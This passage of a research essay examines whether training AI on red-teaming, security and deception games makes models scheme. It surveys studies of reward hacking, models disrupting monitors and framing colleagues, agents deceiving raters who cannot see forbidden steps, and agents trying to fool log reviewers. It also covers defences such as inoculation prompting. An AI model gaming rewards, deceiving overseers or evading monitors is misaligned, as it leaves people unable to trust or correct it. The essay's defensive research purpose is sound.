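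When misalignment did follow from learning to cheat, most of it appeared in two tests, which measure whether a model will disrupt a monitor and whether it will frame a colleague. One run of the small model Olmo 7B framed the colleague 65 per cent of the time but disrupted the monitor only 4 per cent of the time, for an overall misalignment score of 12.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed when it learned to cheat from its instructions. The comparison models, trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled, mostly behaved better, although those based on Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

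These two tests are closer to the critics' worry than questions about making money quickly, because both involve outmaneuvering someone who might hold the model to account. But they still measure willingness rather than skill, so a model that frames a colleague clumsily scores the same as one that does it well.

Golechha and colleagues also found that training on about 70,000 invented documents about cheating raised the misalignment scores of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had seen no such rise. The finding bears on whether published research can affect a model through its training data. But this training used an enormous number of documents about cheating and nothing else, so it doesn't show that a few papers on auditing in a normal training set would have the same effect.

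Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a model learned to cheat when 1 per cent of the example solutions it imitated were cheats. Later reinforcement learning made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports that reward hacking led to broader misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B, even after the model had been trained on documents that presented such hacks as compatible with good behaviour.

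For legitimate security work, the lesson is more about how training is graded than about its subject, because these experiments reward cheating on a task rather than finding flaws in a program that someone asked the model to attack. Some of OpenAI's training before the July 2026 attack also rewarded cheating.

### How the set-up changes the outcome

The same reward can push models in different directions. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 open models of up to 14 billion parameters to give advice to simulated users. Half of the users would be pleased by harmful advice. One of them, an aspiring fashion model, hopes to hear that taking up smoking is a good way to stay thin. The reward was the user's satisfaction, which tone and personal attention also raised, so a model could score well without endorsing anything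 harmful.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared how harmfully each model treated vulnerable users and everyone else. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in an environment that cast the model as a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). They exploited them more in an environment that cast the model as a general assistant giving advice (+0.81) and in one about political opinions (+0.72). By changing one feature at a time, the researchers traced the reversal to features such as the model's role and how openly the prompt signalled that a user was easy to exploit. Standard safety benchmarks mostly failed to predict which models would exploit vulnerable users.

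None of the three environments involves security. But a research manager can't use a model's size, its benchmark scores or an experiment on another task to predict whether security work will make it behave worse in other settings. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning itself offers some protection, because it can only strengthen what a model already does on its own. A model that almost never proposes something harmful is seldom rewarded for it. Training on another model's transcripts bypasses that protection.

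*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, May 2026) did use legitimate security tasks, and its title could lead people to expect an answer to the present question. David and Gervais compared each of four models with a version from which other people had removed the tendency to refuse. All the models worked on 30 authorised tasks in a closed environment, such as locating a known flaw, proving that an input could trigger it and checking that a repair worked. The researchers recorded success, refusals, unsafe actions and whether each report rested on evidence the agent had examined.

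With refusals removed, the larger Gemma 4 model completed 14.0 per cent of its security runs and took no unsafe actions, while the official version completed 0.7 per cent. But the gap also appeared on ordinary coding tasks, and the result was reversed for Qwen2.5-Coder, which completed 2.0 per cent with refusals removed and 5.3 per cent in its official version. David and Gervais conclude that refusal rates alone explain little about how such agents behave. They did not train any models or look for hidden aims. Their results describe how safety training affects security work, so they don't show whether security work affects safety.

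### Training to win people over

The relevant tests of whether skill carries over have a model practise persuasion or deception in one setting and then face a different audience in another. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. GPT-4o-mini played the audience, and the two models learned from the messages it preferred.

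Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons between a trained model and its original. The relative increases sound alarming, and the absolute ones are mostly small:

| Measure | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: false product claims | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Qwen: false claims in election messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Qwen: false claims on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
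| Llama: false claims on social media | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

These figures come from the same tasks the models had trained on, but with new products, candidates and news stories. They show that competition can reward lying, but not whether the models would lie in other settings.

El and Zou report a more telling result as a check on their method. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the original, and the people preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. So persuasion learned on a language model did carry over to human readers, which none of the red-teaming experiments had tested. The share of descriptions with false claims rose by only about a third of a percentage point, far too little to explain a six-point advantage over an even split, so the skill that transferred seems to have been mostly ordinary salesmanship.

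Agents gain much more from lying when the person rating their work can't see all of it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that training agents for task success drove their deception rate to nearly 100 per cent on all three of its tasks, because the agents could take useful forbidden steps that the rater never saw. The agents were practising against something very like an overseer, but the figures again cover only the tasks they were trained on.

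### Games of hidden roles

Researchers often study deception with games such as Werewolf and Among Us, in which a few players secretly work against the rest while posing as ordinary members of the group. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games among 18 models and rated each model separately on how well it won as an impostor and as a crew member hunting for impostors. Models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks were much better impostors than the others, but no better at catching impostors.

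That pattern would fit a schemer, but none of the 18 models had trained on the game, and the reasoning models differed from the rest in age, size and general ability. The comparison therefore can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference. More deception also doesn't always improve play. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) covers 1,100 games in which impostors mostly equivocated, and did so more under suspicion, but rarely won more often as a result. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents competing for contracts deceived more when told they were allowed to, but didn't win more.

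Training on social deduction games has had mixed success even at the games themselves. Self-play in *One Model, All Roles* (2026) raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55 to 72 per cent. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained on six games, using only the final win or loss as the reward, and got erratic results that often did not last.

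The most direct test of transfer appeared in November. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games, then tested it on those and three new ones. It first imitated the winning turns of stronger models and then learned by reinforcement from wins and losses against a single opponent, Gemma-3-27B. The researchers also tested it against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never met. Its win rates over all six games were:

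| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden player, familiar opponent | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding the hidden player, new opponent | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Staying hidden, familiar opponent | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Staying hidden, new opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model a better detective against both opponents, but a better deceiver only against the one it had practised on. Imitation had already helped the model hide from the new opponent, so deceptive skill can carry over to some extent, but the long reinforcement learning that followed did not make it any better at hiding from that opponent.

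If the same holds for research agents, an attacker that has learned to fool one target would have a considerable advantage over a monitor built on the model it trained against, but little advantage over a monitor built differently. Sharing a model in this way is common when a company uses its own models for both jobs. More varied opponents might also produce a more general skill, as He and colleagues suggest. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders for roughly that reason.

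Training in the games also changed how the model behaved in conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from the person it is talking to. It told outright falsehoods in 62 per cent of these conversations before training, 47 per cent after imitation and 31 per cent after the longest reinforcement learning. Over the reinforcement stage, concealment and equivocation rose from 27 to 45 per cent, while the share of truthful answers did not change significantly. The same shift had occurred in the games, where the model told fewer lies that other players could disprove and more often accused players it knew to be innocent.

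This should not be counted as an improvement in honesty, because overseers can check a false statement against the record, but an omission gives them nothing to check. However, the test records how the assistant answers, not whether the other party is deceived, so it shows a change in behavior but doesn't measure skill at deceiving. It also covers only one small model, whose other gains on new games varied considerably between training runs.

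The transfer was limited. Across 17 competitive games, the model improved at those with hidden roles but showed no significant change at bluffing games. He and colleagues cite negotiation research with a similar result, in which training in one kind of bargaining helped most with other kinds that have a similar structure.

There seems to be no comparable test for red-teaming. GPT-Red's skill carried over to new attack tasks, but nobody has reported whether it also became better at misleading the people who supervise it.

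### Evidence from people

People often cite two human experiments on this question, and the results suggest opposite answers. Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues (2015) worked with three-year-olds who did not lie in a simple hiding game, even though lying would have won them the prize. Some of the children were then taught about what other people know, believe and want, while others were taught about physical objects. Although nobody had taught them to lie, the children who had learned about minds began to deceive consistently, and significantly more than the other group. The change lasted for more than a month.

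This study is a clear case of Yudkowsky's fear that knowledge of other minds leads to deception. But the children started out not knowing that another person can believe something false. Language models have already learned this from millions of stories, so a few more lessons can't teach it to them. The game also gave the children a reason to lie, so the study shows what happens when someone who would gain by lying learns how. That fits a model that already has hidden aims much better than one that doesn't.

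Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley (2010) studied world-class poker players, professional bridge players and American professional soccer players, who all make a living partly by being unpredictable. The professionals played simple laboratory games in which, as in the two-route example earlier, the best policy is to randomise in fixed proportions. They strayed from the ideal proportions much as students did, and the economists concluded that the professionals probably could not carry their skill over to an unfamiliar setting. An earlier study had found near-perfect play among soccer players, so the question remains open.

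The professionals' failure resembles the hidden player's failure against a new opponent, and He and colleagues cite another parallel in models. Reinforcement learning on false-belief tests improved small models' performance on them, but the gain disappeared when the structure of the task changed. However, a laboratory game with abstract payoffs is very different from a poker table. The difference would be much smaller for an AI that red-teams other models and then faces a monitor, because both tasks involve text, code and a language model deciding whether to be suspicious. I would put little weight on either human study when judging a particular research job.

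### The experiment nobody has published

No published study has trained a model on real defensive research and then tested it for scheming. The nearest evidence comes from models trained on something else, such as games or rigged coding tasks, and from models that did security work without being trained on it. Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 can't show whether such training leads to scheming, because the two models may differ in many ways besides their cyber training.

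A proper experiment would take several copies of one model and give each the same amount of reinforcement learning on different work:

| Copy | Training |
|---|---|
| A | Demanding software and mathematics tasks, with no attacks |
| B | Finding flaws in programs and breaking ciphers, with a sound grader |
| C | Red-teaming and auditing other models, with a sound grader |
| D | The same tasks as C, with the statement of permission removed |
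| E | The same tasks as B, with a grader that the model can fool |

Copy A is essential because any training that makes a model more capable will probably also make it better at deceiving. Subtracting A's result from B's gives the effect of attacking fixed targets, and subtracting it from C's gives the effect of attacking targets that react. Comparing D with C repeats Betley's control in a realistic setting. Comparing E with B separates the habit of attacking from the habit of cheating, which the existing studies can't do.

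To measure skill, the researchers would tell each copy to complete a hidden side task while a monitor reads its work, and count how often it succeeds without being caught. They would hold the monitor's false-alarm rate constant and include some monitors unlike any model used in training, because He and colleagues found a difference between familiar and new opponents. To measure conduct, they would observe each copy, without any such instruction, in situations where it could gain by deceiving its overseer. Some of those situations should resemble the training tasks, including their permission notices, because Dubiński and colleagues found behavior in such situations that the plain questions had missed.

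Measuring conduct takes a great many trials. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent trials, the highest rate consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is about

3 / n.

Schreiber and Goldstein collected 720 completions from each model, which could at best rule out failure rates above 0.4 per cent. Anthropic's internal monitoring has found misconduct in about one case in 10,000, and ruling out a rate that low would take 30,000 trials without a failure. The researchers would also have to repeat each training run several times, because emergent misalignment has appeared in one run and not in the next with the same model and data.

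A scheming model might recognise the conduct tests and behave well in them, so a clean result there would be weaker evidence than a clean result on the skill tests, where the model is following an instruction to do its best. The experiment would also have to use large models. Universities could afford to run it on small ones, but the insecure-code effect was consistent only above 200 billion parameters, so finding nothing in a small model would be little evidence about the systems that companies want to deploy. For now, only the companies have both the models and the training tasks.

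## Choosing what to hand over and how to set up the work

A research manager who wants to give an adversarial job to an AI has several chances to reduce the risk that the job teaches it to deceive. The earliest choices usually matter most, because a job that gives no practice in deception doesn't need safeguards against that practice. Later choices only limit which model gains the skill or how readily the model uses it.

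### Changing the question

Many jobs have a version with a fixed target or a provable answer. A company worried about intruders can have an AI search a copy of its software for flaws instead of having it break into the live network. A team that fears a model is scheming can test whether the model can get around oversight, as Google DeepMind's stealth tests do, without a theory of the model's goals. In these versions, the AI doing the work gets little practice at predicting people, and its results are easier to check.

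The drawback is a narrower answer. Searching a copy of a system won't show whether its security team would notice an intruder, and a test of a model's ability is reassuring only if the model fails.

The change has failed if the AI starts reasoning about people who have no part in the task, such as whoever will review its log. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 began with fixed targets and ended up trying to fool an imagined reader. A manager who sees this should stop the job and check whether any tasks have no honest solution and whether the grader is easy to fool.

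### Using a finished model

The next choice is to use a finished model and keep its transcripts out of training, so that the work changes no model's weights. Models may not need to train on such transcripts to find flaws well, since Anthropic says it never trained Mythos Preview on security tasks. But the developer can't use records of successful work that could improve the next model, and has to keep them away from every team that collects training data.

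Written notes also need attention, because the attackers run by Kurakin and colleagues improved a great deal just by keeping a list of strategies. A manager can read these notes between jobs and delete what the next job doesn't need.

The arrangement has failed if a later model has learned information found only in the transcripts. One check is to put a random string in every transcript and test whether later models can complete it. This detects transcripts copied directly into the training data, but not training data that another model wrote after reading them.

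### Training a separate attacker

GPT-Red's results show that some work benefits from attack training. A developer can confine such training to a separate model that few people can use and that does no other work.

What other models learn from the attacker also matters. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks, which doesn't reward GPT-5.6 for writing attacks. Training it to imitate GPT-Red's transcripts would have taught it to write them. Restricting access to an attacker is also no substitute for giving it separate weights. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so any attack skill the restricted version gained in training is also in the general one.

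A separate attacker model can be very expensive to train, as GPT-Red was, and would be a target for theft. It is a warning sign if a general-release model improves much faster at writing attacks than at other tasks of similar difficulty.

### Stating the purpose and inoculation prompting

A developer who trains a model on attacks can state in the training data why the work is legitimate. This takes almost no effort if the statement is true, and in the insecure-code experiments it removed most of the broad misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues found that some of the misconduct came back when a prompt resembled the training data.

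Inoculation prompting goes further by explicitly requesting bad behavior during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. They added an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to each training request, then left it out after training. The resulting models cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the same programs without the instruction. The method also reduced flattery, abusive replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

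This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the cheating, so training does less to make cheating the model's default. The more reliably an instruction made the model misbehave before training, the better it tended to protect against that default, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. A developer can therefore compare wordings before training. Small differences still matter, since changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

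Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues tested reinforcement learning and found that two inoculated models cheated on nearly every task during training but almost never cheated after the instruction was removed. Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Mythos Preview. But they also cite a finding that it gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

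Even when inoculation works, it improves a model's conduct without reducing its skill at cheating, and this bears directly on Yudkowsky's argument. Khalifa's models practised cheating throughout their training. The instruction affected when they cheated afterwards, but there is no reason to think it made them worse at it.

When inoculation fails, the misconduct usually returns in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil, and later got misaligned answers by calling it "a direct, honest assistant". The problem was smaller in an experiment where a model trained on false answers to trivia questions that it had written itself, as in reinforcement learning. Only the exact training instruction brought misalignment back, in 11.6 per cent of answers. Developers should therefore test with the inoculation wording,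 its opposite and ordinary permission notices. They should also check whether the model has become more willing to show the inoculated behaviour when asked, as happened with two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested.

Two refinements address these leaks. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) left the instruction off the 5 per cent of examples that were free of bad conduct and repeated those examples until they made up a quarter of the training. Compared with plain inoculation, this preserved more of the wanted skill and led to less bad conduct under unrelated prompts. Bad examples hidden among the clean ones did far more harm than good examples inoculated by mistake, so a developer should check a research transcript carefully before counting it as clean.

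Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with an invented token that users cannot type, and removed the token before deployment. They compared their method with that of Dymkiewicz and colleagues on a model trained on reckless sports advice. Typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time with the Dymkiewicz method and 0.1 per cent of the time with the new one. The new method failed against flattery and harassment. An attacker with access to the weights could also recover much of the bad behaviour in two of three models, because the method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

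### Defences during training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, a study that first appeared in August 2025, compared inoculation with four other defences. Two of them penalise a model for moving away from its original self. One compares the models' predictions:

training loss = usual loss + λ × (difference between new and original predictions),

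where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other compares their internal activity.

A third defence uses a persona vector, which is the average difference in a model's internal activity between answering as an evil assistant and answering as a helpful one. Developers add this vector during training and remove it afterwards. While it is present, the weights don't have to shift in that direction to fit the bad examples.

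The last defence mixes in ordinary good examples. Its best version picks them with the help of models that are already misaligned, giving each example the score

(misaligned models' loss − aligned model's loss) / (aligned model's loss + ε).

A model's loss is high when it assigns a low probability to the example's answer, and ε is a small constant that keeps a few very low losses from dominating. An example scores high when an aligned model would be likely to write it and a misaligned one would not.

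The table below shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over four sets of bad training examples on code, law, medicine and security. The last column comes from a separate test of whether a smaller model could still learn mathematics by reinforcement learning. That model scored 66.3 per cent before training.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Mathematics score after reinforcement learning |
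|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Penalty on changed predictions | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Penalty on changed internal activity | 18.8% | not tested |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 91.0% |
| Random good examples (5% extra) | 2.2% | 91.3% |
| Selected good examples (5% extra) | 1.0% | not tested |

The persona vector gave the best protection in fine-tuning but did very badly in reinforcement learning. When Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, models trained with the penalty on changed predictions learned almost nothing, while unprotected models reached 30 to 38 per cent. The penalty might also prevent a model from learning an unusual security skill. Selected good examples did best overall, and their main drawbacks are the extra training and the work of scoring candidates.

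The reinforcement learning test measured only whether the model learned mathematics, so it doesn't show whether any of these defences prevents misalignment during reinforcement learning. Most of the other figures each come from a single training run.

Mixing in good data can also hide a problem, as it did with insecure code. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who relies on mixing in good data for security training should test the model with questions that resemble security work.

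Safeguards can also weaken as training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a defence that stops fine-tuning from strengthening a few internal features linked to misconduct. The defence reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent, but the misconduct returned under prolonged training. Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that inoculation weakens in the same way. Research training may run for a long time, so a developer should repeat the conduct tests throughout and keep earlier copies of the model to return to.

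### Keeping the overseer's part with people

People can keep for themselves the parts of a job that involve predicting overseers, such as working out what a monitor would miss or what evidence would persuade a safety reviewer. A list of design principles from Yudkowsky's fiction, reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, calls this "operator-looping". The operators do a key or dangerous step themselves if they can understand it and if doing so doesn't make the system too slow to be useful. The list also recommends putting safety questions to a separate component and never letting the part that searches for solutions use the answers.

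Treutlein and colleagues divided their audit similarly, and the researcher who gave the verdicts caught saboteurs that the automated audit alone would have missed.

Reviewing the AI's work takes skilled people's time, which automation was supposed to save. The review has failed if reviewers approve whatever the AI gives them. A manager can test for this by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers find.

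### An AI that does not model minds

Yudkowsky preferred a more radical option than any of these, an AI that doesn't think about minds at all, with an alarm in case it starts. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia to which he contributed much of the material on AI, describes such a system as one that models minds only in an approved and limited way. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and to the period when, according to Arbital, scientists gained no prestige by discussing what goes on inside people's heads.

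In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, then researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a fuller argument for avoiding models of people. They imagined an AI that designs a city's transport system, and people who examine the design before building it. A design that looks good to them probably is good if the AI has no information about them, but an AI with a model of them may have produced something that merely looks good. They compared this to a student studying past exam papers instead of the subject.

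Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose that one design in ten is good, and that every good design looks good. If one bad design in twenty also looks good by accident, a design that passes is good with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69 per cent.

If the AI can make half of its bad designs look good, that falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18 per cent.

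Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that an AI's ignorance of people gives only partial protection. Developers who reject flawed designs and adjust the system until one passes are also selecting for designs that fool them. This selection is weaker, though, because it happens only when somebody rejects a design, not at every step of the AI's own search.

They also listed reasons why the plan is difficult. Many useful tasks concern people, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer. Arbital adds that developers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modelling a human, including when it was modelling something that humans had affected. A commenter below the article doubts that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that is safe until it starts thinking about people, and would take such behaviour as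 a sign that something was deeply wrong with the system.

Language models fail the condition from the start. Their training text is full of people's beliefs, plans and lies, and predicting what a character will say next often depends on what that character knows. They now recognise tests and speculate about their graders. An alarm for any thought about minds would sound at the first request, because understanding a request means working out what someone wants. Yudkowsky's rule is to end the whole line of research when the alarm sounds, so it would rule out every language model.

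Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated environments would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Such training might suit a system for proving theorems. But general language models found the recent attacks on HAWK and structured lattices, so a manager who insisted on an AI without models of people would have to give up the models that are producing results.

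A weaker version of the alarm is practical today. An AI working on a cipher or a copied program has no need to think about what its reviewers will believe, so a monitor can stop the run if it finds such reasoning. The July agents would have set off this alarm because they planned explicitly in their private reasoning. Developers should not train the model to avoid the alarm, since that could remove the visible signs of this thinking without stopping it. The alarm will also miss models that can control what their reasoning reveals, and it is of little use in auditing, which requires the AI to think about another mind.

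### The case against holding back

Withholding adversarial work from AI also has drawbacks. Organisations that used Mythos Preview reported many more serious vulnerabilities than they had in 2025, and a flaw that defenders don't find stays open to attackers, who may also have capable models. If nobody attacks a model in testing, it reaches the public with its weaknesses unfixed. Keeping attack tasks out of training may also achieve little, since Opus 5 became much better at writing exploits even though Anthropic didn't train it on cyber tasks.

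The argument about unpatched software is a very strong reason to use AI for this work but a much weaker reason to train AI on it, because the developer gains less from adding attack tasks if general training already supplies most of the skill. In one test, Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5, and repairing a flaw usually requires finding it but not fully exploiting it. The case for training is stronger for red-teaming, because GPT-Red found attacks that the general model it started from could not.

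### Three jobs

Proving a cipher secure is the easiest of the three to hand over. People write the theorem, which specifies the moves the attacker may make and the mathematical problem assumed to be hard. The AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. No step depends on persuading a reader, so a developer can reasonably train on this work without a separate model or inoculation. The theorem is the weak point, because an AI that can edit the definitions could make it trivial, for instance by giving the attacker no moves. The manager should finalize the statement in advance, have a cryptographer read it, and stop the run if the AI changes it or looks for bugs in the checker.

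To find flaws in a browser, the manager should give a finished model a copy of the browser in a closed environment without internet access. A script can confirm each finding by rerunning the input that triggered the flaw. Any real flaw counts, so the manager doesn't need a judge model to decide whether the AI used the intended one, and the AI has no judge to mislead. Asking only for the triggering input gives the AI less practice at exploitation, but makes it harder to tell which flaws are serious. The manager can allow full exploits when a flaw's severity is disputed. A person should send the reports to the browser's maintainers.

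If this isn't enough and the developer wants to train on the task, it should use a separate model with restricted access, grade its work with a program and state the true purpose. It should also mix in selected good examples and test how the model behaves on prompts that resemble authorised security work. The main reason to stop is if the model tries to reach anything outside the copy.

Only parts of auditing a model for hidden aims can be turned into work with a fixed target. One is reading the model's internals, because the weights don't react to being examined. Another is testing whether the model is able to evade oversight, because those tests don't depend on its aims. For the rest, the auditor should be a model that has finished training, and its transcripts should stay out of training data because they are worked examples of making another AI believe something false. Real system prompts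 and code can supply much of the realism that the auditor would otherwise have to invent.

The manager should also choose an auditor from a different model family than the monitors that watch the company's own agents, even if the only one available is less capable. In the hidden-role games of He and colleagues, reinforcement learning helped a model deceive the opponent it had practised against but not a new one. People should set the scenarios' aims, read a sample of raw transcripts and give the verdict. Before trusting the arrangement, they should test it on models with planted faults. If it misses those faults or its summaries leave out what the transcripts contain, they should not use it to clear a model for release.
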